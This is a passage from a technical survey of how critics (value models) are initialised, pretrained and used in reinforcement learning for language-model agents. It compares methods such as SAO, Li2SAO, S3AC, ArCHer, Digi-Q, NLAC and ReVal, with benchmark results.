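The timing supports the cold-critic explanation better for tool use than for text. With the tool, LiSAO's training accuracy was already behind at step 25, at 44% against 55%. It caught up as the critic's explained variance rose from 0.1 at step 50 to 0.4 at step 200. On text, LiSAO kept pace for the first 50 steps, when its critic was worst, and fell behind after explained variance had turned positive. Bai and colleagues attribute that later gap to the task, because a group of answers to the same problem already provides a good baseline and a single reward for a single answer leaves a critic little to add. The final lead on tool use is small for a test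 of 90 problems.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen et al., 2026) used PPO to train UI-TARS-7B, a model that reads screenshots and taps or types, on eight tasks on real Android systems in the cloud. With a randomly initialised critic and no warm-up, the policy collapsed immediately. Returns in this setting lie between 0 and 1, but a random critic can predict values well outside that range. If it predicts 3 for one screen and −2 for the next, the temporal-difference error is about −5, which is much larger in magnitude than a reward of 1.

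Shen and colleagues examined the gradients inside an untrained critic. Its new output layer computes $v = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the pre-trained network's internal state and $w$ is a set of new weights. If the prediction is wrong by $e$, the gradient is $e\,h$ with respect to $w$ and $e\,w$ with respect to $h$. Since $w$ starts out much smaller than $h$, the new layer receives nearly all of the gradient. In a 35-billion-parameter critic, this layer had only 2,048 weights but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates.

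Training programs usually cap the size of the whole gradient, so a large gradient in the new layer also shrinks the updates to all the pre-trained layers. A cap of 1, which is common for actors, shrank 99.7% of the critic's updates, while a cap of 10 shrank 12.5%. However, the critic's loss at the end of pretraining was 0.20 with either cap, so this shrinking seems to do little lasting harm.

### Warm-up and a sensible starting value

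The simplest remedy is to freeze the actor until the critic has learned something. In the phone experiments, a 30-step warm-up prevented the collapse. LiSAO's ten-step warm-up left its critic worse than useless. This suggests that developers should end the warm-up when the critic passes a test, not after a fixed number of steps.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) measured how much the quality of the warm-up matters. Its method, CARL, trains a model to answer questions with a search engine and Python. CARL divides each episode into segments, such as writing a search, extracting facts from the results and giving the answer. A segment's advantage is the critic's estimate after the segment minus its estimate before, except that the last segment uses the actual reward. This is $\lambda = 0$, which makes CARL's actor almost as dependent on its critic as an actor that follows $Q$.

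The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two facts. The second column shows how often the critic scores a question the model can answer unaided higher than one it can't. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Warm-up data | Critic's ranking accuracy | CARL | PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 39.2 | 37.5 |
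| Random questions | 0.72 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| Balanced mix of questions within and beyond the model's knowledge | 0.93 | 47.9 | 42.8 |

Without the warm-up, CARL scored 8.7 points lower and PPO 5.3 points lower. The first two rows are single runs, but the error formula predicts a larger drop for CARL because it gives more weight to its critic. That weight helps once the critic is good. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model with the full warm-up and three seeds, CARL averaged 48.0 over five benchmarks at $\lambda = 0$ and 40.9 at $\lambda = 1$.

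Another remedy requires no extra training. Beechey and colleagues set the critic's output layer so that it initially predicted 0.1 for every screen. This prevented the collapse about as well as a warm-up did, and learning was faster because the actor could start at once. If $\gamma = 1$, a constant prediction makes every temporal-difference error zero except the last, which is the reward minus 0.1. PPO then reinforces successes with a weight of 0.9 and discourages failures with a weight of 0.1 until the critic's predictions begin to differ between screens. Shen and colleagues similarly shrank the random weights in their critic's output layer from a standard deviation of 0.01 to about 0.0005. This lowered the average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45, though by the end of pretraining the two critics had nearly the same loss.

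A $Q$-critic that starts by giving every command the same value cannot steer the actor towards the wrong ones. But soft actor-critic also rewards entropy, and equal values do nothing to offset that reward. The actor would drift towards choosing every command equally often and lose the preferences it learned in pre-training. An off-policy method therefore still needs to freeze the actor at first or penalize it for moving away from the original model.

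Bootstrapping from a weak critic also hurt the phone agent. When a crash cuts an episode short, the standard procedure uses the critic's estimate for the value of the missing steps. Beechey and colleagues found that the agent learned faster and had higher final success when they assumed this value was zero. PPO can restrict bootstrapping in this way because most of its episodes have a real ending. But in an off-policy critic with one-step targets, every target except the one for an episode's final step includes the critic's own estimate.

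### Pretraining the critic on recorded episodes

A warm-up usually lasts a few dozen steps. **Value pretraining** trains the critic for longer, on a large set of recorded episodes, before reinforcement learning begins. In VC-PPO, these episodes came from the initial policy. Hou and colleagues report that a much larger set is essential for SAO, but their ablation tables include no run without pretraining.

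Shen and colleagues argue that the variety of a critic's training data matters as well as its size. A weak initial policy rarely produces long, correct responses. Only 5.0% of its responses over 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for the same model after 1,600 training steps. A critic trained only on the weak policy's responses could learn that long responses fail, and then penalise the long, correct reasoning that training is meant to encourage.

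One experiment compared a critic pretrained on the initial policy's responses with one pretrained on responses from policies of different strengths. The second critic predicted returns better early in training, but the first caught up as it learned online. After 1,600 steps, the actor trained with the second critic averaged 80.8 on seven benchmarks, and the actor trained with the first averaged 79.9. The varied data set also had five times as many responses and nearly ten times as many tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. That data set also drew on earlier experiments, which a developer training a model for the first time would not have.

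Experiments with off-policy $Q$-critics suggest that a pretrained critic can limit fine-tuning. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms, starting from actors that had learned by imitating recorded movements. Instead of carrying over a critic trained on the same recordings, as is usual, they gave the actor a new critic with a short warm-up of 10,000 updates. With one algorithm, this raised success on a puzzle from below 40% to about 70%. It also helped with arranging three cubes, but made little difference in most other cases.

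They attribute this to the poor attempts that dominate such recordings. Bootstrapping spreads the low returns backwards, which makes the critic too pessimistic about what the improved actor can do. Shen's varied data included episodes from strong policies, and Shen's critic learned from actual returns, so the two findings are compatible. Both suggest that a critic needs training examples of the kind of success the actor will reach later. A replay buffer that starts with only a weak model's failures would not provide them.

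### SAO: keeping the critic accurate

Pretraining gives the critic a good start, but the critic can become inaccurate as the actor changes. SAO is the most developed attempt to keep a critic accurate while a language-model agent trains asynchronously. It samples one episode per prompt, so no episode has to wait for a group to finish, and the critic has to supply the baseline.

SAO's rule for stale data is stricter than PPO's clip. SAO computes each token's importance ratio using the probability that the rollout engine recorded. If the ratio falls outside a fixed range, SAO excludes the token from the gradient, whatever the sign of its advantage. The range is 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding, so SAO would exclude the bad action from the earlier example, whose ratio was 12.

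SAO estimates values at every token the model writes, but skips the text that the environment returns. If an action ends at token $a_{i,\text{end}}$ and the next action starts at $a_{i+1,0}$, the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(a_{i+1,0}) - V(a_{i,\text{end}}).$$

The critic therefore never has to predict the value of a half-finished web page or error message. This answers Turn-PPO's objection that one critic cannot fit both kinds of token, while keeping token-level credit. Hou and colleagues also tested two versions that assign one value to each turn. After 400 steps, these scored 85.8 and 87.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8 for the token-level version.

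The critic gets two updates for every update of the actor, with a learning rate five times as high. It does not train its attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones. When Hou and colleagues trained all of its weights, the gradients were much larger than the actor's, and most of the instability came from those layers. They tested these choices on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solves mathematics problems with Python:

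| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers trained too | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, without SAO's masking | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Replacing the critic with a running average hurt performance by far the most. The evidence for the other choices is less consistent. Freezing attention added nearly seven points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, but almost nothing on BeyondAIME. The VAPO run collapsed after about 90 steps, so its scores are from before the collapse.

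On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the untrained model resolved 23.0%, GRPO with the same masking resolved 27.0%, and SAO resolved 29.8%, or 14 more issues than GRPO. SAO also beat the same version of GRPO by about four points on each of four mathematics benchmarks. The two methods performed similarly early on, and SAO pulled ahead after roughly 400 steps, which fits with a critic becoming more useful as it learns.

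Hou and colleagues also rewarded the model for writing in a particular style, and changed that style twice during training. SAO recovered faster after each change than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, because the average still reflected rewards for the old style.

SAO has since been used in the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time. This shows that the method is practical for a model that large, but Hou and colleagues published no comparison with GRPO at that size. Shen and colleagues list one other method, CompactionRL, that applies PPO with single rollouts to large models. It is meant for agents that compress their context during long tasks.

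### A group baseline until the critic is ready

Bai and colleagues' own remedy, Li2SAO, published in October 2026, needs no pretrained critic. It starts as GRPO, with eight attempts per prompt, so the actor learns by comparing attempts within each group and an untrained critic's errors cannot affect it. Once the critic passes a test, Li2SAO switches to SAO's single attempts.

Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each attempt's reward minus the group's mean. Suppose seven of eight attempts at an easy problem succeed. A critic trained on raw rewards could do well by predicting 0.875 for all eight, without identifying the one that failed. After subtracting the mean, the targets are +0.125 for the successes and −0.875 for the failure, and the critic has to tell them apart. The program ignores tokens before the attempts diverge, and adds a second loss that pushes each success's final score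 above each failure's.

The switch happens when, for ten steps in a row, explained variance exceeds 0.2 and the critic ranks at least 65% of success–failure pairs correctly. It can happen no earlier than step 60 and no later than step 150. In the experiments it came at step 142 on text and step 137 with the tool, much later than the end of a ten-step warm-up. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved in a single attempt.

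| Method | Text, step 100 | Text, step 500 | Tool, step 100 | Tool, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li2SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Li2SAO removes the early deficit. At step 100 it leads GRPO by 7.4 points on text, but the critic cannot have caused this lead, because the actor was still using GRPO's advantages. SAO's masking rule, which Li2SAO applies from the start, may explain it, or the two runs may have differed by chance. Either way, not all of the final lead on text is evidence for the critic.

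Bai and colleagues trained two 30-billion-parameter models for 200 steps. On SWE-bench Verified, Li2SAO resolved 27.2% of the issues with one model and 54.2% with the other. The best group-based method resolved 25.8% and 53.6%, so Li2SAO led by seven issues and three issues, respectively. LiSAO, whose critic had no value pretraining, still finished slightly ahead of GRPO on both models. Value pretraining may speed up learning, but it does not seem necessary.

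### Results up to 397 billion parameters

In the largest published comparison, Shen and colleagues tested S3AC against a strengthened version of GRPO, using several attempts per prompt for both. S3AC combines several of these remedies: pretraining on varied data, a small initial output layer, frozen attention and, for the critic, a higher learning rate and two passes over each batch. Each row averages a different set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

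| Model | GRPO variant | S3AC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 85.1 | 87.3 |

On the first three models, S3AC also used its critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. With randomly chosen prompts, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 79.0, so about a third of the full method's gain came from prompt selection. The 397-billion-parameter run used random prompts, so prompt selection did not contribute to its 2.2-point gain.

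The critic made a bigger difference with one attempt per prompt. On the 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC reached 80.9, while two methods without a critic peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. Those two methods compare each reward with the batch average, so failing a nearly impossible problem counts against the model as much as failing an easy one. S3AC's critic gave long failures on hard prompts an advantage near zero and heavily penalised failures on easy prompts. On R1-Distill-1.5B, however, one of the methods without a critic scored 30.4, slightly higher than S3AC's 29.8.

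Even useful critics had an explained variance of only 0.31 to 0.67 near the end of these runs. Explained variance can't reach 1, because the same half-finished answer can lead to success or failure. The results are weak evidence about agents, because all the tasks were single-answer reasoning problems and Shen and colleagues did not repeat the training runs with different seeds.

### Should the critic change the actor's weights?

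SAO, Li2SAO and S3AC give the critic its own copy of the network. CARL attaches the critic to the actor's network, and both train the shared layers, which avoids holding a second model in memory. Kumar and colleagues consider a warm-up essential in this design. Without one, they write, random early gradients from the critic corrupt the shared layers, and the policy has to unlearn the damage.

CARL lost 8.7 points without a warm-up, but this ablation does not show that gradients from the untrained critic caused the loss by corrupting the shared weights. The critic's final layer starts at zero, so it first predicts 0.5 everywhere and sends no gradient into the shared layers. Gradients reach those layers after the first few updates, but by then the actor is also receiving misleading advantages from a poor critic. Either could account for the loss. The PPO baseline, which uses separate networks,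 also lost points, so corruption of shared weights is not the only problem.

If the actor and critic share layers, critic updates during warm-up change the actor's probabilities even while the actor's own training is switched off. Kumar and colleagues limit this by training the shared layers at a tenth of the critic's learning rate during warm-up. In MAGELLAN, an extra success predictor slowed learning when it shared adapters with the agent. None of these studies directly compares shared and separate weights for the critic. Until one does, separate weights are the safer choice for a valuable pre-trained actor if there is enough memory.

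### May a fresh critic guide the actor during warm-up?

In the robot-arm experiments, the actor generally did better after warm-up if it had followed the new critic's $Q$ from the first update as well as imitating the recordings, rather than only imitating them while the critic warmed up. The difference was clearest on the harder cube tasks. The warm-up took only 0.5% of training, and the critic became useful within that time. Skipping the warm-up altogether could still make training unstable.

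Two features of the setup probably made this safe. The actor's loss kept a term that pulled it towards the recorded movements, which limited how far a misleading $Q$ could shift it. The warm-up also used only existing recordings, so even if the actor got worse for a while, it could not fill the data with its own failures, as the phone agent could. A language-model version would need an equivalent of both, such as a penalty for diverging from the original model and a buffer of recorded episodes. The robot networks were small and their actions were continuous movements, so the result justifies testing the method on language models but not recommending it for them.

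### Critics that reason before they score

All the critics described so far read the text once and output a number. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this design is part of the problem. Predicting whether a half-finished solution will succeed can require many reasoning steps in sequence, but a single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers. They trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model on mathematics problems, with ten seeds for each size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied widely between seeds.

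The alternative is a **generative critic**, a language model that writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the actor's size and recent success rate, because a value depends on which actor will finish the solution. These critics were more accurate at every size and improved as they grew, but they still needed training. GPT-5, prompted with the same information, had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

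Shen and colleagues' results complicate the claim about size, because their ordinary critic had a lower loss at 397 billion parameters than at 35 billion. But the two critics trained on different data, so the losses are not strictly comparable.

After reinforcement learning, the actor trained with a generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, which uses a pretrained ordinary critic, and 50.2% for GRPO. Each iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much compute as in standard PPO, which is a lot for a gain of 1.5 points over VC-PPO.

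Shan and colleagues sampled several possible next segments of a solution and checked how often each critic picked the best one. This ranking test is the result that matters most for off-policy methods. In mathematics, the next situation is the old text plus the new segment, so scoring the extended text amounts to estimating $Q$ for that segment.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
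|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Both critics had finished pretraining, but the ordinary one still missed the best of eight options four times out of five, so an actor that followed its scores would often move towards the wrong segment.

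## Can off-policy critics handle agents that write free text?

Small experiments suggest that off-policy critics can handle agents that write free text. The training program can estimate the average value of the model's possible messages by sampling a few, since it can't evaluate them all. ArCHer, a 2024 method, trained multi-turn agents this way from a replay buffer. Later methods changed what the critic produces or how the actor learns from it. One of them, ReVal, gets values from the language model's own outputs instead of a separate critic.

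### Where the sum breaks down

Soft actor-critic's losses sum over every action the agent could take. SAC-GLAM can compute these sums exactly for about eight commands, but free text allows far too many messages to list.

Treating each token as an action keeps the set of actions finite. Yang and colleagues give typical vocabulary sizes of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. A critic with one output per token could score the whole vocabulary in a single pass, just as a language model computes all its token probabilities at once, so the amount of computation is manageable. Learning the values is much harder, because at each position the buffer records only what followed the token the agent chose. With one-step targets, a reward at the end of a 4,000-token episode would also take thousands of passes to affect the value estimates for the first tokens.

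In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) tried token-level Q-learning on multi-turn tasks and never got a score above zero. They also ran ILQL, from *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022). ILQL learns token values from recordings and uses them to adjust the probabilities of the model that produced the recordings. On one task it took more than ten days to converge, while imitating the best episodes took less than a day.

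The alternative is to treat a whole message as the action and estimate the sum by sampling:

$$\sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\,Q(s',b) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(s',b_k), \qquad b_k \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The current model can write the messages $b_k$ for any stored situation, and the critic can score them without sending them to the environment. They need no importance ratio because the current policy wrote them. However, the actor learns only about messages it happens to write, whereas SAC-GLAM's exact sum also raises the probability of a good command that the model almost never chooses.

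### ArCHer: a critic for messages, an actor for tokens

ArCHer trains two value models, $Q$ and $V$, on whole messages, and an actor that produces tokens. With bars again marking slow-moving copies, the losses for the value models are

$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s'))^2\big], \qquad J_V = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[(V(s) - \bar Q(s,a))^2\big],$$

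and the actor follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid s, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big].$$

Only the $J_Q$ update uses the old policy's message, along with the recorded reward and next situation that resulted from it. The other two updates use new messages from the current actor.

In Twenty Questions, the agent loses a point for every question until it guesses a hidden word. The buffer might hold a step in which the agent asked "Is it an animal?" and the answer was no. The current actor then writes two possible next questions, "Can you eat it?", which the critic scores at −7, and "Is it blue?", which it scores at −11. $V$ moves towards the average score, −9. With $V$ at −9 and $\gamma = 1$, the target for the stored question is $-1 - 9 = -10$. "Can you eat it?" has an advantage of +2, so training makes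 each of its tokens more likely, and "Is it blue?" has an advantage of −2.

Scoring whole messages rather than tokens also shortens the chain of estimates that depend on one another. Zhou and colleagues derive worst-case bounds on the squared error of the estimated advantages, and the bound for a token-level critic is larger than the bound for a message-level critic by a factor of $\gamma\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the maximum message length in tokens. With $L = 64$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor is 7.6.

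They tested ArCHer on a detective story, two versions of Twenty Questions, a similar game about cities, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The actor was GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, and the critic used a small text encoder, RoBERTa-base. There were three main baselines:

- token-level PPO;
- filtered imitation, which copies the best 10% of recent episodes;
- CHAI, which uses an off-policy critic to pick among five messages from a frozen model.

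ArCHer finished highest on every task except the detective story, where it tied with the best baseline.

The paper's headline claim of a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency rests on one threshold in one game. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average return in Twenty Questions just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. This threshold is low, since the worst possible return is −20 and plain imitation scored −16.8 in a separate test on recorded games. PPO also did worse than the two baselines that reuse data, and no baseline combined fresh data with a message-level critic, so the hundredfold figure mixes the benefits of replay and a shorter horizon.

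A test on the city game isolates the effect of replay better. Learning was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 episodes. Larger buffers made it stable, but beyond a certain size, extra data made no difference. The largest actor, Mistral 7B, learned Twenty Questions much faster than GPT-2 did, which is encouraging, but this was an easy version of the game with only ten words.

### From short questions to 10,000-token chunks

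ArCHer's agents write brief messages. Current agents may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and it isn't obvious that a critic can judge so much text at once. The best evidence comes from mathematical proofs. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with a method called AC2.

AC2 cuts a stored solution at a random point and has the current model write several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The critic scores the text at the end of each continuation, so none of them has to reach the end of the proof. A continuation's advantage is its score minus the group's average.

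The method relies on the critic for a problem only if the critic's recent error is low across all problems and even lower on that one, and the model has solved that problem at least once. Otherwise, the continuations run to the end and receive real rewards. The critic is the same language model with a different prompt, which includes an earlier correct solution if there is one.

On a set of olympiad-level proofs, GRPO reached its best score, 18.5%, after 120 training steps. AC2 passed that score after 90 steps and peaked at 20.6%. Runs that skipped the accuracy check or used 2,000-token chunks stopped improving early. A version with very old data in its buffer did about as well as the standard version.

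The buffer has a smaller role here than in ArCHer, because old solutions supply only starting points, and both the actor and the critic learn from new continuations. This works for proofs because the program can resume one by feeding its text back in. An agent can't resume a call after the customer hangs up, so its critic has to learn from the recorded reply.

### Digi-Q: choosing among sampled actions

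ArCHer's actor update depends on new games to correct the critic. When Zhou and colleagues trained on a fixed set of recorded games instead, the policy gradient ended with a return of −20, the worst possible. This was probably because the actor learned to write messages that were not in the recordings and that the critic overrated, with no new games to correct the critic. Imitating the recorded messages, weighted by their advantages, gave a return of −14.1.

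Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, found a less cautious alternative for an agent that taps and types on an emulated Android phone. Its data were about 2,300 episodes recorded by AutoUI, a model with roughly a billion parameters. Digi-Q learns from them in three stages:

1. It fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text, to predict whether an action will visibly change the screen.
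2. It freezes that model and trains a small $Q$ network on its internal features, using ArCHer's critic losses. Only about 1% of the parameters change.
3. For each recorded screen, it samples 16 actions from a copy of the policy that made the recordings. The actor learns to imitate the one with the highest $Q$, provided that its $Q$ exceeds $V$.

The last stage uses no importance ratios and never directly lowers an action's probability, which removes one source of instability. The critic can also be less accurate than readers might expect from the number 16, because picking any better-than-average action still improves the actor.

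The table shows success rates on two sets of test tasks. DigiRL is an earlier method that uses a state-value function $V$ and learns only from the actions the agent took.

| Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoUI, before training | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Filtered imitation of the recordings | 54.5% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL on the recordings | 59.0% | 47.6% |
| Digi-Q on the recordings | 71.2% | 58.0% |
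| DigiRL with new interaction | 74.5% | 57.3% |

Digi-Q roughly matched the online version of DigiRL, which could keep interacting with the phone during training. The scores are averages of three runs on 96 tasks, so Digi-Q's lead of more than ten points over offline DigiRL is stronger evidence of a real difference than its small gaps from online DigiRL.

Every stage mattered on the shopping tasks. Without the fine-tuning, success was 31.9%, because the critic gave every tap on a screen nearly the same value. Such a critic might serve PPO as a baseline, but it is useless for choosing between taps. Training the critic on full returns instead of bootstrapped targets gave 37.5%. Keeping the original critic but replacing imitation of the best action with a policy gradient also gave 37.5%. Advantage-weighted imitation, which had made ArCHer work on recorded games, scored 19.4%, below the policy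 that collected the training data.

The main gap in this evidence is that the critic was never tested with an actor that kept improving. Bai and colleagues expect that continued online training would need a more robust critic, because the agent's behavior would drift away from the critic's training data.

A simpler option is to leave the language model unchanged and use the critic at inference time. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) uses a single linear layer on a frozen model as the critic and trains it from a replay buffer with one-step targets. In each turn of a conversation, the model writes several guesses about the user's intent, the critic scores them, and the program samples one with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$ to guide the reply. This works even with a commercial model whose weights are private. But every turn requires several generations, and the agent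 can never do better than the best candidate the frozen model proposes. CHAI, which had the same limitation, improved faster than ArCHer at first but levelled off at a lower performance.

### A critic that writes its criticism

Choosing among samples fails if all of them are bad. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic's numerical score with text, which can include suggestions for a better option. The method, NLAC, uses one language model for every role, with a different prompt for each.

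Suppose the replay buffer holds a step in which a customer-service agent cancelled an order without checking the customer's identity. The model writes a short summary predicting how the conversation will go from the situation recorded after that step. It then combines this prediction with the recorded result, which is that the cancellation went through. The combined summary becomes the training target for predicting what follows from cancelling the order. This is bootstrapping with text, and like numerical bootstrapping, it needs only one recorded step.

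To train the actor, the current model writes an action $a$ for a stored situation. The critic predicts what would follow and writes a critique, perhaps that cancelling now breaks the company's rules. The model then writes a revised action $a^{\text{rev}}$, such as asking for an e-mail address, and the actor's loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a^{\text{rev}} \mid s).$$

The actor thus learns to produce the revision directly, without the critique. Soft actor-critic also moves the actor towards an improved version of itself, but builds that version from $Q$ values for all the actions.

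Hong, Liu and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on Twenty Questions and on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with tools and a simulated customer. On τ-bench they trained only on retail tasks, so the airline column shows how well the training transfers to another domain. In the replay version, half of each batch came from a buffer.

| Model | Method | Twenty Questions | Retail | Airline |
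|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 17.2% | 31% | 14% |
| | GRPO | 18.4% | 32% | 11% |
| | NLAC, fresh data | 26.0% | 42% | 22% |
| | NLAC, half replay | 26.4% | 39% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B | PPO | 24.0% | 52% | 41% |
| | GRPO | 25.6% | 49% | 39% |
| | NLAC, fresh data | 32.1% | 56% | 43% |
| | NLAC, half replay | 30.8% | 58% | 41% |

Replay halved the number of new episodes with little change in the scores. NLAC also outperformed PPO and GRPO without replay, so its lead comes from the critique and revision. On τ-bench, that lead was smaller for the larger model. On single-answer mathematics, where there are no later turns to predict, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better with NLAC than with PPO.

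When another language model turned the written critic's critiques into probabilities of success, they explained 33% of the variance in retail returns, compared with 41% for an ordinary numerical critic trained on the same episodes. The critiques were still useful for revising actions. With the smaller model, a variant that instead sampled several actions and imitated the one with the best critique reached 29% on retail, 13 points below revision. The experiments did not include an actor that follows a numerical off-policy $Q$, so whether NLAC would beat ArCHer at the same size remains open. NLAC also depends on a base model that can already predict plausible outcomes and correct its own mistakes.

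### Reading values from the model's own probabilities

ReVal avoids the cost of a second model by using a fact about reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving a reference model. Suppose training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

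where $Q$ and $V$ count later penalties as well as rewards. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

In a fully trained model, the change in an action's log-probability is therefore its advantage divided by $\beta$.

For example, suppose the reference model goes to the blue lion with probability 0.7 and to the blue rose with probability 0.3. The rose earns a reward of 1, the lion earns 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. Then $V = 0.5\log(0.7 + 0.3e^2) = 0.535$, and the best policy goes to the rose 76% of the time. The identity holds, since $0.5\log(0.76/0.3) = 0.465 = 1 - 0.535$.

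When a model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, each token leads to exactly one next situation, the old text plus that token. If there is no discounting, adding the identity over all the tokens cancels every intermediate value:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - V(x).$$

This equality holds for any answer, whichever policy generated it. Training can therefore use old answers, without an importance ratio, by reducing the gap between the two sides. OAPL, which Ritter and colleagues used to train on data 400 updates old, also builds on a KL-penalised objective.

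### Q-SFT and ShiQ

Two earlier methods also stored values in a language model's existing outputs. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, used the probabilities themselves. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards the recorded token with full weight. Q-SFT uses the token's estimated value as the weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, and spreads the remainder over the other tokens. If the old policy chose a token half the time and its value is 0.8, the learned probability comes out near 0.4, and dividing by the old policy's 0.5 recovers the value. The one-step target does this division for the next token:

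$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \frac{p_\theta(a' \mid s')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a' \mid s')}.$$

The method needs no new output layer, so it starts with everything the model learned in pre-training. It learns from a fixed set of recordings, and its tests included multi-turn games and dialogue.

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) builds its value function from the model's **logits**, the raw scores that are turned into token probabilities. Pre-training does not settle the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. But that level matters in a value function, where it sets the estimate of how good the current situation is. Training naively on the raw logits would therefore change the model even if every reward were zero. ShiQ removes this false signal at the start of training by measuring both logits and values relative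 to the reference model. Each training target also spans many tokens, so a final reward can reach the first token without passing through every token in between. The paper tests the method on single answers and on BFCL-V3, a multi-turn function-calling benchmark.

### ReVal: the same idea with a replay buffer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, added a replay buffer and called the result ReVal. Its loss for a stored answer is

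$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + V_\theta(x) - V_{\text{ref}}(x) - \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $V_\theta(x)$ is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits for the first token.

The models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and were trained on single-answer mathematics problems. TBRM, in the table below, is a similar method that lacks the correction $V_{\text{ref}}$ and uses each batch once. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

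| Model | Before training | GRPO | TBRM | ReVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 34.7 | 43.4 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.7 | 38.4 | 36.9 | 39.6 |

These runs reused data only lightly. The buffer held the answers from the latest five rounds, and each answer was used in about two updates. Heavier reuse sped up learning when the model trained on a single hard problem. ReVal, with eight updates per round, reached a score of 95 after 9 rounds, while GRPO took 33. The gain was much smaller on the full training set with one answer per prompt, where ReVal needed 470 rounds and GRPO needed 580.

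The identity depends on a penalty for moving away from the reference, but this penalty also limits how much the model can learn. As the policy moves away, the log-ratio grows until it offsets the reward and learning stalls. The 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 200 steps unless the program reset the reference to the current policy. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 only pulls the model back towards the reference, so for this model Wang, Li and colleagues also subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as GRPO does.

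The penalty also has to suit the length of the answers. The experiments set $\beta$ to 0.002 for answers of about 5,000 tokens and 0.02 for answers of about 600. For a correct answer, the first three terms of the loss then have a combined target of 500 for the longer answers and 50 for the shorter ones, which is about 0.1 per token in both cases. No single value of $\beta$ suits an agent whose episodes range from a few hundred tokens to many thousands.

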